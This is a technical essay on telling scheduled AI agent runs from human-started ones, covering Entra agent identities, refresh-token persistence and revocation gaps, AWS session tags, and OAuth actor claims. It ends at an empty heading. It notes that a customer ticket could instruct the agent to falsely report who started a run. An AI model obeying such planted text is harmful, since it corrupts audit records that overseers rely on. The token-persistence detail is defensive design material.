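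Whether the agent has kept a refresh token depends on how its developer wrote it. Microsoft's *On-behalf-of flows with MSAL.NET* is a guide to a library that many programs use to get tokens. The library's ordinary on-behalf-of method stores no refresh token, but a separate method for long-running processes does. The program calls this method once while it has the user's token, and the library saves the delegation under a session key. Later the program supplies only the key, and the library uses the saved refresh token whenever it needs a new access token.

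If the triage agent used that second method in March, a timer can start it at 02:00 in September and supply the key. The blueprint authenticates as usual, Entra accepts the refresh token, and the ticket system receives a delegated token with the engineer as its subject. She may be asleep and may have forgotten giving permission.

A single sign-in can last six months because each use of a refresh token returns a new one. Microsoft gives most refresh tokens a default lifetime of 90 days, so a job that runs every night could keep the sign-in going until somebody revokes it.

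Revoking it is harder than it sounds. Microsoft treats tokens differently if they belong to confidential clients, which are programs that can keep a secret because they run on a server. It classes every agent entity as a confidential client. The table below applies Microsoft's general rules for these clients to the engineer's delegation.

| Event | The agent's refresh token |
|---|---|
| The engineer's password expires, or she changes it | Still works |
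| She uses single sign-out | Still works |
| An administrator resets her password in the Azure portal | Still works |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | Stops working |
| She or an administrator revokes her refresh tokens | Stops working |

So if an engineer changes her password because she suspects a theft, the nightly job would keep running in her name. Another Microsoft page gives a password change as an example of an event that revokes a session and doesn't mention this exception, so an administrator who read only that page could easily expect the job to stop.

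A rule that makes users sign in again every hour wouldn't stop it either, because for confidential clients, Entra defers that rule during background sign-ins until the user next signs in interactively. Entra can still require a new sign-in for other reasons, in which case the library reports an error and the job has to wait until the user signs in.

Entra's sign-in log helps somewhat because it has a separate category for non-interactive user sign-ins, which Microsoft describes as sign-ins that a program makes on a user's behalf without asking for an authentication factor. The 02:00 renewal should appear there, but the agent's token exchanges during the engineer's own 14:37 run presumably do too, because an agent never signs in interactively. Checking whether the engineer recently signed in interactively isn't conclusive, since by default Entra can leave a user signed in for a rolling 90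 days.

Copilot Studio's reliance on the maker's credentials has the same effect, since scheduled runs then use one employee's authority. For an agent to run unattended, Microsoft required its actions as well as its triggers to use those credentials. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, administrators were to get a setting from 25 August 2026, off by default, that stops an agent's tools from using maker-provided credentials. Turning it on would remove this kind of stored authority, but some scheduled agents would probably stop working because no user is present to supply credentials instead.

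### Keeping the scheduler's identity to the scheduler

Two agent identities can distinguish scheduled runs from those an engineer starts with "Run now". The company creates `triage-nightly` for the scheduler and `triage-oncall` for engineers' requests. It then changes the button to start the job's stored prompt, the same one used at night, under the `triage-oncall` principal.

Microsoft's planning guide recommends one identity per logical agent by default, which would put both kinds of run under one name. It allows more identities where a company has to attribute actions to a particular agent, give agents different permissions or retire them separately, but advises against them for extra copies of the same agent. The guide doesn't discuss triggers, but the triage company needs attribution and permissions that differ between night and day, which are close to the reasons the guide allows.

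The next decision is whether the two identities can share a blueprint. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, explains that a request for an intermediate token names the wanted agent identity in one field, and that the blueprint's credential is valid for all of its agent identities. If both triage identities belong to one blueprint, the service that handles engineers' requests can get a token for `triage-nightly` by changing that field, whether because of a programming mistake or an intruder.

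Sharing a blueprint is therefore adequate if the company only wants tidy records of software it trusts. Microsoft also says that separate log entries are no reason to add blueprints, because each agent identity already has its own entries. If the company wants `triage-nightly` in a log to be evidence that the scheduler made the call, it needs a second blueprint whose credential only the scheduler can use.

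A second blueprint achieves little if both credentials are on the same machine. Microsoft treats agents that share a runtime, secrets, file system and network as one trust boundary, so an intruder who compromises one should be assumed to have compromised them all. The triage agent's two runs have so far used one server, where a process the engineer starts might well be able to read the scheduler's secret. The company should move the scheduled job to its own container or machine. It can also replace the secret with a managed identity, a credential the cloud platform provides to a particular piece of software, leaving no stored secret to copy.

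This arrangement also limits where stored delegations can be used. A refresh token works only for one combination of user and client, and the agent has to authenticate through its blueprint each time it uses one. A token that Entra issued to `triage-oncall` should therefore be useless to the scheduler, even if someone copies it there. The remaining risk is that a developer adds a timer inside the on-call service, such as a "repeat this every night" option on the chat page.

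Rules about how long to keep delegations can address that risk. For short runs, the on-call service can use the ordinary method and store no refresh token. Longer runs, such as the backlog of three thousand tickets, need one because the engineer's access token may expire before the agent finishes. The service can save that delegation under a key used only for that run and call the library's stop function at the end. It should also set its own time limit for entries it fails to remove, since the library has no suggested limit. Deleting the saved copy doesn't revoke the token, and Entra leaves old refresh tokens valid after use, so a copy someone took earlier could keep working until it expires or an administrator revokes it.

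### Dedicated roles at AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a similar separation in *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, but its purpose is to tell agents from humans and stop an agent from acquiring a human's permissions. AWS grants access through roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. It recommends creating a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name such as `agent-role-triage` and a tag that marks it as an agent's. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that forbids anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for human operators.

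When an agent works for a user, AWS recommends that it keep its own identity and carry the user's as extra information. In one pattern AWS describes, which needs custom code, the token's subject is the agent and an additional claim called `onBehalfOf` names the user. In Entra's delegated token, the user is the subject and the agent is the caller. A log that keeps only the subject would therefore omit the agent under Entra and the user under the AWS pattern.

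AWS's scheme of one role per agent type separates the triage agent's actions from the engineer's own work, but the agent's scheduled runs and the runs she starts share a role. The company could extend the scheme with two roles, `agent-role-triage-nightly` and `agent-role-triage-oncall`. A trust policy, the rule that determines who may take on a role, could let only the scheduler use the nightly one. Investigators could then search by role name, which AWS recommends as the main filter because tags don't appear in every service's log entries.

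Intermediate services can undo this separation. AWS sells a gateway that passes agents' calls to their tools, and each gateway has a single role. Depending on how the company connects it to the ticket system, calls from both triage roles could arrive under the gateway's credentials. The gateway also passes along the user's identity, which would still distinguish the engineer's run if her request included it. AWS's agent identity service can also store users' tokens. While a stored token for an outside service remains valid, an agent may fetch it without asking the user to sign in again, so a company using the service needs to limit stored delegations as it would with Entra.

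### Agent sessions in Snowflake

Snowflake, a cloud database service, is itself the resource server. It determines whether an agent is active from how a session enters and authenticates. Snowflake's *Agent identity* distinguishes delegated agents, whose sessions belong to a user, from autonomous agents, which have their own `SERVICE_AGENT` accounts. The function `IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED` returns true for both. An administrator can use it to hide a sensitive column from any agent, even one acting for a user who can see that column.

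Snowflake's query history also has a column for the type of agent. For agents built outside Snowflake, the value is `EXTERNAL_AGENT` whether the agent used its own account or a user's authority. An investigator also needs the account name to tell whose authority the agent used, and still can't tell from that whether the run was scheduled. To separate scheduled runs from user requests, the company would create two `SERVICE_AGENT` accounts, or one for the scheduler and a delegated connection for engineers.

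Two accounts can have different limits. Snowflake lets an administrator cap what an agent may do in a session. The cap can reduce an account's existing privileges but never add to them. The company could limit the nightly account to reading and let engineers' sessions write to a test area.

Snowflake doesn't treat a session as agentic when a program connects with only a programmatic access token for a user's account. If the engineer puts such a token in a cron job, her nightly agent's session looks like one of her ordinary sessions, and the rules for agents don't apply to it.

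### The triage agent with two principals

Suppose the triage company uses Entra and does all this. Engineers now start the agent from a web page that requires them to sign in. The permissions and time limit below are invented, like the earlier log.

| | `triage-nightly` | `triage-oncall` |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credential | The scheduler's container | The start page's server |
| When it requests a token | When a scheduled job is due | When a signed-in engineer asks for a run |
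| Kind of token | App-only | Delegated, with the engineer as subject |
| What it may do | Read new tickets, set priorities, assign teams, write the summary | The same, and close tickets if the engineer may close them |
| Stored delegation | None | One per run, for at most twelve hours |

The two principals have separate blueprints, each with its own managed identity. The ticket system now copies both the caller and the subject from the token into its log.

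| Field | Run that the timer started | Run that the engineer started |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 02:00:41 | 6 October 2026, 14:37:12 |
| Caller (`azp`) | triage-nightly | triage-oncall |
| Subject (`oid`) | triage-nightly | The engineer's account |
| Type of subject (`idtyp`) | app | user |
| Client name | triage-agent/2.4 | triage-agent/2.4 |
| Action | Set priority of ticket 51207 to high | Set priority of ticket 51260 to high |

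Microsoft recommends using both values and the two `xms` claims for audit records. If the record omitted the caller, the 14:37 entry would look like the engineer's own edit.

If the company had used separate principals earlier, the engineer's run during the 02:00 outage would have been easy to find, because it would have appeared under `triage-oncall` with her name even though it began at the same minute as the nightly job. The thief who made four hundred changes one afternoon would also have stood out, because `triage-nightly` has no history of afternoon activity and `triage-oncall` has no history of bursts that large.

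A thief would also gain less from stealing the on-call credential than from stealing the old `svc-triage` secret. The company has granted `triage-oncall` no permissions of its own, so without a user's token the thief could get only an app-only token that allows nothing in the ticket system. Any delegations stored on the same server would still be at risk, which is another reason to keep few of them. The company can disable either identity without disabling the other, whereas Salesforce customers could not stop the intruder from using Drift's connection without stopping Drift from using it too.

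The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes traceable identity and least privilege among its ten principles for managing agents' risks. Least privilege means giving each identity only the access its work requires, and the company needs it mainly for `triage-nightly`. Delegated access in Entra is limited to what the signed-in user is allowed to reach, while Microsoft describes autonomous access as broad and covering the whole organisation. The company therefore has to narrow the permissions of the unattended `triage-nightly` identity by hand.

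Some runs still don't fit. `triage-nightly` can't close tickets, so if the engineer approves the nightly agent's 02:03 request at 08:15, the close goes through under `triage-oncall` with her as the subject. That entry correctly shows who authorized the close, but an investigator who takes `triage-oncall` to mean that a person started the run will be wrong.

### What the extra identities cost

Each new identity needs people to look after it. Microsoft tells companies to give every agent identity a sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose, and an owner, who manages it technically. Sponsors should confirm every six to twelve months that the agent is still needed, and administrators should check every quarter for unused identities and those whose sponsor has left. A company with ten agents that run both on a schedule and at users' request would go from ten identities to twenty, doubling this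 work.

Microsoft warns that an orphaned agent's user account doesn't appear as disabled or deleted, although it can no longer authenticate, and that administrators have to delete it by hand. The triage agent doesn't need one, and Microsoft advises companies to create them only when a system requires a user account.

All ten scheduled identities could share one blueprint and all ten on-call identities another, so the number of blueprints needn't grow as fast as the number of identities. Ten is well below the limit of 250 identities per blueprint that Datadog Security Labs reports for each organisation. Entra includes the blueprint's ID in the token, so that one field would separate scheduled from requested work across all the agents. However, a stolen scheduler credential would give access to ten identities instead of one. Microsoft recommends logging the blueprint's ID but advises against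 granting access based on it, because that would admit every agent under the blueprint.

The two identities' permissions can also diverge. A developer might add a step that reads the customer database, test it successfully through the start page, and forget to grant `triage-nightly` the same access, so the nightly run fails. Blueprints offer their agent identities a shared baseline of permissions, but these are delegated permissions, so they don't cover the nightly run, which is app-only. Microsoft suggests keeping permission settings in source control, where colleagues can review a change to one identity and ask whether the other needs it too.

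Engineers are more tempted to borrow the scheduler's credential when debugging. If the nightly job failed because of a missing permission, they can't reproduce the fault under `triage-oncall`. But borrowing the credential, even for an afternoon, again makes their sessions hard to distinguish from scheduled runs. A separate test environment with its own nightly identity avoids this but adds another identity to manage. In production, the company could let engineers rerun the job under `triage-nightly`, provided the scheduler records who requested each rerun. The name would then no longer guarantee that a timer started the run.

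Software can use the wrong identity by accident. Microsoft's sample app-only token is valid for just over eight hours. If the 02:00 process left such a token in a cache that both services could read, a run that the engineer started at 09:00 might pick it up and appear as `triage-nightly`. An outside scheduler that calls the start page with an engineer's saved sign-in would make a scheduled run appear to be that engineer's.

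The company can look for such errors by comparing Entra's sign-in log with the schedule. Token requests are worth checking if they come from `triage-nightly` when no job is due, or from `triage-oncall` at 2 a.m. every day. Microsoft provides filters for agents' sign-ins, but its documentation uses the labels inconsistently. One page uses "agent ID user" for an agent's user account, while another uses it for agent identities that access resources. An administrator should check a real log entry before writing an alert that depends on the label.

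An agent that only reads public documentation probably doesn't need a second identity. It can use a single identity with app-only tokens for scheduled runs and delegated tokens for user requests. A second identity is worth maintaining when the two kinds of run should have different permissions or when someone may later have to prove which kind made a change.

The company could add a third identity for runs that the monitoring tool starts, but the thirty nightly runs each month would still share `triage-nightly`, which wouldn't distinguish one from another. Entra allows an agent to create a temporary identity for one task and delete it afterwards, though Microsoft cautions that creating it causes an unpredictable delay. For large numbers of short-lived objects, such as meetings or documents, Microsoft considers separate identities impractical and recommends a shared identity with session identifiers.

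## Recording what started each session

With two principals, the triage company can separate scheduled work from requested work, but its thirty nightly runs a month still share one name. The company could instead keep a single principal and issue a new session identity for each run. A session identity consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The run's credentials carry both, and the receiving systems can log them. One attribute, the trigger label, records what started the run.

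A label is more flexible than a principal. It can show whether the timer, the engineer or the monitoring tool started a session, without adding another account for administrators to review. But sessions can easily be mislabeled, so the company has to decide which software may write the label.

### Systems older than agents

For decades, Windows has recorded how accounts log on. Its security log records each successful logon as event 4624, which includes a logon type. Type 2 is a logon at the keyboard, type 10 is a remote desktop logon and type 4 is a batch logon. Task Scheduler, the Windows counterpart of cron, uses a batch logon for a job that has to run whether or not its owner is logged on. Later entries on the same computer repeat the logon's ID, so an investigator can trace a process back to its logon.

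On a Windows server, the triage agent's 02:00 run would belong to a batch logon, and a run that the engineer started from a command window would belong to her interactive logon. But if she pressed "Run" in Task Scheduler, Windows would record another batch logon. The logon type also stays on the computer where the logon happened, so if either run opened a file on a second Windows server, that server would normally record a network logon (type 3).

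The Linux audit system gives each process a login user ID and a session ID, which its child processes inherit. The login ID stays the same when someone switches to another account with `sudo`, so it still identifies the person who logged in. It doesn't show whether a person or a schedule started the process, because cron normally sets a login ID too, and a job in an engineer's own cron table has the same one as the commands she types. The session ID is more useful because it leads to the log entry for the start of the session, which names the program that opened it, such as cron or the remote-login service.

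Many Linux servers now use systemd timers in place of cron. Systemd launches the process both when a timer fires and when an engineer types `systemctl start`, so a system service normally has no login ID in either case. Linux records the missing ID as the reserved value 4294967295.

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, comes closest to putting a trigger label in a credential. A job can request a signed identity token, which a cloud service may accept in place of a stored secret. GitHub fills in the token's claims, and the job's code can't change them. The `event_name` claim names the event that started the run, such as `schedule` for a timer, `workflow_dispatch` for a manual start or `push` for new code.

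The token also has an `actor` claim, which contains an account name even when a timer started the run. For a scheduled workflow, GitHub generally names the person who last changed the schedule, but it can instead name someone who changes the repository's default branch. If a receiving service logs `actor` but not `event_name`, a scheduled 02:00 run will appear in its log under the name of an engineer who edited the schedule months ago.

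GitHub's event names can be misleading too. An outside scheduler can start a workflow through the API, and GitHub will record `workflow_dispatch`, the same event it records when a person starts one manually. If an engineer reruns a failed scheduled job, `event_name` stays `schedule`, though the `run_attempt` claim rises to 2.

Some agent platforms keep a similar field. x1agent, a small platform, stores a `triggered_by` value of `user` or `scheduler` for every session, according to its *Sessions and the scheduler*. It leaves the user ID empty for scheduled runs, so they aren't attributed to someone who didn't request them. It also stores the time a scheduled run was due, so a late run can still be matched to the schedule. But it records every start through its API as `user`, which would include starts by an outside scheduler. The label is also stored in the platform's own database, so the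 systems that the agent calls can see it only if the platform also puts it in the agent's credentials.

### Names and tags on AWS sessions

AWS lets a company put such a label in the credentials. A program that takes on an AWS role starts a role session and receives temporary credentials for it from AWS's Security Token Service. CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services, records the start of the session and many of the actions taken during it. The program that requests the session can describe it in three ways.

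| | Role session name | Source identity | Session tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Telling sessions of one role apart | Identifying the person or application behind the session | Any attribute, with up to 50 tags per session |
| When the session takes on another role | The caller gives a new name | The value stays the same | The tag disappears unless the caller made it transitive |
| Where CloudTrail records it | Start of the session and its actions | Start of the session and most actions | Start of the session |

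The session name is a good place to record a run's ID. AWS announced in *Now easily identify the identity responsible for the actions performed* (2020) that an administrator can require a program to use a particular session name when it takes on a role.

AWS (2021) added the source identity a year later, so that investigators could find out who used a role without piecing together several log entries. For the triage agent, the scheduler could set it to `triage-scheduler` and the start page could set it to the engineer's user name. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the value can have 2 to 64 characters and can't change during the session. AWS doesn't control what callers put there and tells customers to control it themselves.

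A session tag suits the trigger label better, because it leaves the source identity free for a name. A role's trust policy can require a tag and restrict its values. In an example from AWS, a user may set `Department` only to Engineering or Marketing. The triage company could let the scheduler's account set only `Trigger=schedule` and the start page's account only `Trigger=person`. AWS would then refuse to open a session if the scheduler's request set `Trigger=person` or omitted the tag.

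AWS also accepts tags inside a signed token from an identity provider such as Entra. The identity provider can then set the tags, and the program that starts the agent only passes the token on.

The tag doesn't appear in later log entries, so an investigator who finds a suspicious edit has to take its session name, look up the start of that session and read the tag there. AWS recommends this method, but it only works if each run has its own session name, and AWS's sample code always uses `mcp-server-session`. If the triage company copied that name, it would match every session start in the log.

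AWS sets some other session attributes itself. Its reference page lists `aws:ChatbotSourceArn`, which identifies the chat configuration a command came from, and `aws:MultiFactorAuthAge`, the number of seconds since the caller last passed multifactor authentication. A low value for the second is evidence that someone was recently present. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions that carry a person's identity, so that the log includes their user ID for every action. These attributes can link a person to a session, but none has a value that means a timer started it.

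### The keys that mark an AWS-managed server

Two newer AWS condition keys appear to show directly whether a person or a schedule started a session. AWS runs servers that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. When one of these servers forwards an agent's request to another AWS service, it adds `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which names the server. AWS presents the keys as a way to separate calls made with AI from "human-initiated actions".

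By that phrase AWS means calls that a person makes without an agent. The engineer asked for the 14:37 run, but AWS would count its calls as AI-driven, because the agent made them. The keys depend only on the route that the calls took:

| Route to the AWS service | Timer started the run | Engineer started the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls through an AWS-managed MCP server | Both keys present | Both keys present |
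| The agent runs an AWS command in a shell, or its own code calls AWS | No keys | No keys |

The keys also don't identify every call by an agent. AWS points out that coding assistants often have a shell, and that a command run there goes straight to the service with the developer's credentials and without the keys. It suggests removing such general-purpose tools from agents that are supposed to use MCP servers. The same command typed by an engineer also lacks the keys, so a call without them could have come from either a person or an agent.

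The servers also appear in CloudTrail. In AWS's sample entry, the server's name fills the field for the invoking service and replaces both the client name and the source address. An investigator therefore can't see the address of the machine that ran the agent, which might have led to the scheduler. The role and session name remain, so a run ID in the session name would still identify the run. AWS classifies these calls as data events, so CloudTrail records them only if the customer has turned on data-event logging.

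AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether the `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` key is present when a call doesn't use an AWS MCP server. The reference page gives the key's value as false for a direct call, but also lists the key as present only when an MCP server makes the request. The security blog describes the key as absent from direct calls. A rule that looks for "false" might therefore never match.

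### When one service calls another

A label is less useful if it disappears when one service calls another. Suppose the triage agent reads an encrypted attachment from S3, AWS's file storage. S3 then has to call AWS's key service to decrypt it. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that S3 makes this second request with the original caller's permissions, passing on the caller's "identity, permissions, and session attributes". A session tag and a source identity should therefore reach the key service's permission check.

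Details about what started a session may not reach the log. AWS notes that CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company's own login system. Some services don't pass the session on at all. AWS's *Cross-service principal permissions for Wickr* lists the messaging service Wickr as not supporting forward access sessions.

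Keeping the labels is harder when the next service runs the customer's own code. In *AWS marked the agent traffic*, Pico describes an agent that calls a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. The call carries the MCP keys, but the function then deletes a file under its own role, and that request doesn't carry them. Pico is promoting AgentLair, a service that rates agents' behaviour, so has a reason to stress the gap. AWS's reference page doesn't discuss Lambda in its entries for the MCP keys, but it says that a similar key, `aws:CalledVia`, is missing when a service acts under a service role, which fits Pico's account.

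Session tags and source identity are probably lost in the same way, because the function has its own session. The triage company could include the run's ID in the message to the function and have the function log it. But the agent writes that message, so the log would record whatever ID the agent supplied, rather than one set by the scheduler.

### Tokens that name an actor

Outside AWS, the nearest equivalents are in OAuth. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, has one finished standard and at least two drafts relevant to agents.

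| Mechanism | What it adds to a token | Field for the trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `act` claim in RFC 8693 | Who is acting for the token's subject | None | Standard since 2020 |
| Actor profile | What kind of entity each party is | None among the claims Auth0 lists | Proposal by individuals |
| Transaction tokens | One transaction's ID and context | None by name, but the context can hold one | Working-group draft |

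A token can name the engineer as its subject and the triage agent in its `act` claim. If the triage agent hands work to the billing agent, a new token can name the billing agent in `act` and the triage agent in a second `act` nested inside it. RFC 8693 restricts `act` to facts that identify the actor. A trigger is a fact about the run, so it would fit better in a separate claim beside `act`.

*Agent Identity in Tokens* describes how Auth0, a login company, uses `act` with version 00 of the actor-profile draft. Auth0 adds claims that classify the subject and the requesting client as, for example, `user`, `ai_agent`, `service` or `browser_app`. The feature is in early access, and each receiving system has to opt in to the new classifications.

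Auth0's ordinary login tokens don't show whether a timer or a person started the session. Auth0 describes the same claim structure for tokens issued after a password or passkey sign-in and for tokens the agent gets with a stored refresh token. As with Entra, a token the agent obtained at 02:00 with a stored refresh token would therefore look like one from a fresh sign-in.

Auth0's on-behalf-of tokens give a better clue. The engineer signs in through a browser application, and the agent exchanges her token for a new one whose nested `act` identifies that application. Auth0 doesn't support refresh tokens for this exchange, so a timer couldn't use one to renew the delegation months later, but it could still exchange the engineer's original token until that expires (after an hour in Auth0's sample). Under RFC 8693, receivers must base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main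 claims, and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only. The browser application is an earlier actor, so its identity can help an investigator but shouldn't affect whether a call is allowed.

Transaction tokens are the best fit for a trigger label. A company's token service issues one when a request enters its systems, and each internal service passes it along with its own calls. The token is short-lived and signed, and the company could put `trigger: schedule` in a section for context that stays the same between services. The draft doesn't define that name or its permitted values, so two companies could label the same event differently. The tokens are also meant for use within one trust domain, so the triage company couldn't expect an outside ticket vendor to read them.

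Neither draft appears to have become a standard by the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion there about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. A session identity needs the second meaning, because `triage-agent` is the same software at 02:00 and at 14:37. The traceability of agents' delegations was the subject of a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF often uses to find out whether a topic needs its own working group. Flanagan expects that deciding what information these mechanisms should convey will be at least as hard as developing them.

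### Conditions for trusting a label

The scheduler or the login service should set the label, because each directly handles the event that starts the run. The agent has only its prompt to go on, and it reads text from strangers, so a customer could write a ticket that tells it to report that a person started the run. AWS draws a similar distinction between MCP keys and session tags. Callers can't forge the MCP keys because AWS adds them itself, but the program that opens a session chooses the session tags, so the company has to trust that nobody has modified that program. A trust policy that ties each tag value to one caller reduces the amount of code the company has to trust.

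The label should also be part of the credential. If it is sent in a separate header, such as the Baggage header, the agent or any service along the way can replace it. The agent can't alter a signed token or an AWS session tag without obtaining a new credential, so the company shouldn't let it request one with a label of its choice. Including the label in the credential doesn't protect against theft, because a thief who copies the credential also copies the label.

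As with missing delegations, a system that receives no label should record that it received none. In AWS, the multifactor authentication condition key `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` is missing, not false, when a caller uses a long-lived access key. A rule that denies requests only when `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` is false therefore lets these callers through, and AWS's documentation warns against it. A rule that restricts only sessions labelled `schedule` would likewise miss scheduled runs that have no label.

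*Propagate and enforce an explicit executor*, a proposal for the website management system Drupal, would require every agent run to act as a real user account chosen by the trusted entry point. An interactive request would use the signed-in person's account, a scheduled job would use a service account, and queued work would keep the account of the person who queued it. If the account were missing or blocked, the run would stop before the agent used any tool.

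The same plan gives a reason not to rely on trigger labels for security. An earlier version required each run to record its initiator. The developers have since made that field optional because they consider it useful for tracing a run but not a security identity, and they treat any value a caller supplies as untrusted. This works for Drupal because scheduled jobs and people's requests already run under different accounts, which separate them as two principals would. A company that uses one principal for both has no other field to tell them apart, so its label needs stronger protection.

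### The triage agent from start to log entry

Suppose the triage company keeps its tickets in an AWS database that the agent edits directly, so that CloudTrail provides the access log. The agent has one role, `agent-role-triage`. Only the scheduler and the engineers' start page may open sessions for it, and each does so with its own AWS role. At two in the morning, the run starts as follows:

1. The scheduler finds that the nightly job is due and creates an ID for the run, `run-5f21`.
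2. It asks the Security Token Service for a session of `agent-role-triage`, with the run's ID as the session name, `triage-scheduler` as the source identity and `Trigger=schedule` as a transitive tag.
3. The service checks the trust policy, which lets the scheduler use only that source identity and that value of the tag, and returns credentials that last an hour.
4. The scheduler starts the agent in a separate container and gives it the credentials. The agent can't read the scheduler's own.
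5. The agent changes a ticket, and CloudTrail records the role, the session name and the source identity.

At 14:37 the engineer signs in to the start page and asks for a run. The page makes the same request with a new run ID, her user name and `Trigger=person`. With data-event logging on, the company's log would contain entries like these, again invented:

| Field | Run that the timer started | Run that the engineer started |
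|---|---|---|
| Session start: time | 7 October 2026, 02:00:03 | 7 October 2026, 14:36:58 |
| Session start: requested by | The scheduler's role | The start page's role |
| Session start: tag | Trigger=schedule | Trigger=person |
| Ticket change: time | 02:00:41 | 14:37:12 |
| Ticket change: role | agent-role-triage | agent-role-triage |
| Ticket change: session name | run-5f21 | run-5f38 |
| Ticket change: source identity | triage-scheduler | The engineer's user name |

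An investigator needs only the ticket change to tell the two runs apart, because their source identities differ. She looks up the session name to read the label. She can also tell one night's run from the next, which the two-principal arrangement didn't allow.

The company's scheduler and start page still have separate credentials. These now control which programs can open sessions, and the agent never holds either one. If both programs used the same AWS role, the trust policy couldn't distinguish between them, and either could request either label.

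Sessions that share a role can have different permissions. When the scheduler opens a session, it can attach a session policy that narrows what the role allows for that session. The policy could stop the nightly run from deleting tickets, while the engineer's run could still delete them.

Sessions started with the "Run now" button are easy to label correctly if the button leads to the start page. The page sends the stored nightly prompt but sets `Trigger=person`, and a second tag can record which job supplied the prompt. The monitoring tool has its own AWS role and may set only `Trigger=event`. An automatic retry at 02:15 comes from the scheduler and has a new run ID, the label `schedule` and a tag for the attempt number.

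The agent stopped at 02:03, and its one-hour credentials had expired by the time the engineer gave her approval at 08:15. If the start page issues new credentials because she clicked a button, the rest of the run will have the label `person`. The scheduler should instead renew the session with the original run ID and label, and the company should record her approval separately, with her name and the time. An investigator can then see that a timer started the run and that a person approved one step.

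The record of what started a session can also be lost when the triage agent hands work to the billing agent. If the triage agent's session assumes the billing agent's role directly, the transitive tag and the source identity carry over, provided the company has granted the required permissions. If the triage agent instead leaves forty tickets in a queue, AWS carries neither over. Whatever starts the billing agent must then look up the parent run in the company's own records and copy its label from there, because the triage agent could have written anything in the queued message.

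Some sessions will still be mislabelled. An outside scheduler that uses an engineer's saved sign-in to call the start page will receive `Trigger=person`, and the trust policy will allow it. An attacker who breaks into the scheduler can start runs labelled `schedule` at any hour. Comparing session start times with the timetable would reveal the attacker's runs unless they all started at 02:00, and would reveal the outside scheduler's runs if they were regular enough.

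The company should also consider who receives the label. Its own log should include the engineer's name, but an outside ticket vendor may need only `schedule` or `person`. Flanagan warns that identifiers exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services connect one person's activities. If the company sent the same run ID to several vendors, they could match their records of that run. The company could instead give each vendor a different ID and keep its own list linking the IDs.

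## Risk policies that treat the two kinds of run differently

Once the triage company records what started each run, it can write different rules for scheduled and human-initiated runs. Neither Entra nor AWS has a built-in rule that separates the two, so the company has to build one from the conditions each system offers. Entra applies its rules when an agent requests a token, and AWS applies them to each call.

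### What Conditional Access can test

Conditional Access is Entra's system of policies for issuing tokens. If a policy's conditions hold, Entra blocks the request or first requires something, such as multifactor authentication. Entra evaluates its policies whenever it issues or refreshes an access token, based on the token's subject and the resource the token is for. An agent can get a token in three ways, each with a different subject, so different policies apply to each. The settings below come from Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* and *Conditional Access for agent identities*.

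| Kind of token | Whom the policy must select | Conditions | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-only | The agent identity or its blueprint | Agent risk | Block |
| Delegated | The user or her group | Her account's risk, the sign-in's risk and her network location, among others | Block, limit access or demand more verification |
| Delegated, for the agent's own user account | That account | Agent risk, plus device and network if the agent runs on a device that reports them | Block, or require a compliant device |

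Agent risk is Microsoft's rating (low, medium or high) of how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent. The condition is still in preview. The app-only row has no condition for trigger or time of day, so the company can't configure Entra to give `triage-nightly` a token at 02:00 and refuse it one at 15:00.

Administrators can avoid writing a policy for every agent by attaching custom attributes to agent identities and having one policy select all identities with a given value. A company with ten scheduled identities could mark them all `Trigger = schedule` and cover them with one policy, which would also apply to any identities it later marked the same way. Because the attribute describes an identity and not a run, this works only if scheduled and human-initiated runs use separate principals.

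If the company replaces `svc-triage` with agent identities, its access rules can no longer check the caller's location. According to the project notes in Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, rules for ordinary service principals can check location, for example by IP address, as well as risk, but rules for agent identities can check only risk. Source address was the best evidence in the Drift theft, so the company should restrict addresses in the ticket system instead.

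Microsoft warns that without a policy that blocks all agents except approved ones, Entra allows every agent's token request by default. To create this policy, Microsoft tells administrators to select all agent identities, exclude the approved ones, cover all resources and choose "Block". They should start in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would have done without enforcing it. Because this policy excludes approved agents, the company needs a second policy to block `triage-nightly` when its risk is high. Neither policy affects an agent that reaches the ticket system with an API key, because Entra issues no token in that case.

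### The engineer's runs come under rules for users

According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the documentation now states explicitly that selecting an agent identity doesn't cover on-behalf-of traffic. Blocking `triage-oncall` with Conditional Access therefore wouldn't stop the 14:37 run, because the engineer is the subject of its token.

An administrator could easily get this wrong in an emergency. Blocking all agent identities will stop the nightly job and every other app-only agent, but agents that use people's authority will keep working. Disabling `triage-oncall` should be more effective, because Microsoft says this prevents all sign-ins for an agent, and the agent has to authenticate before it can exchange the engineer's token. Blocking the engineers' access to the ticket system would also stop the runs, but the engineers would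 then be unable to use it in their own browsers.

A policy on the ticket system can't distinguish the engineer's own edits from the agent's edits for her, since the subject and the resource are the same. If the company wants an extra check only for agent runs, it can require multifactor authentication on the start page. The engineer then has to pass it to start the agent, but not to edit a ticket herself.

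The location condition also has a different meaning for on-behalf-of traffic. It refers to where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. A rule that requires the office network would therefore check the engineer's laptop but not the agent's server.

When a timer renews a delegation that the engineer gave months ago, Entra applies its user rules to a run that no user has just requested. The company therefore can't rely on the choice between user rules and agent rules to tell human-initiated runs from scheduled ones.

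### What Entra's risk detection would notice

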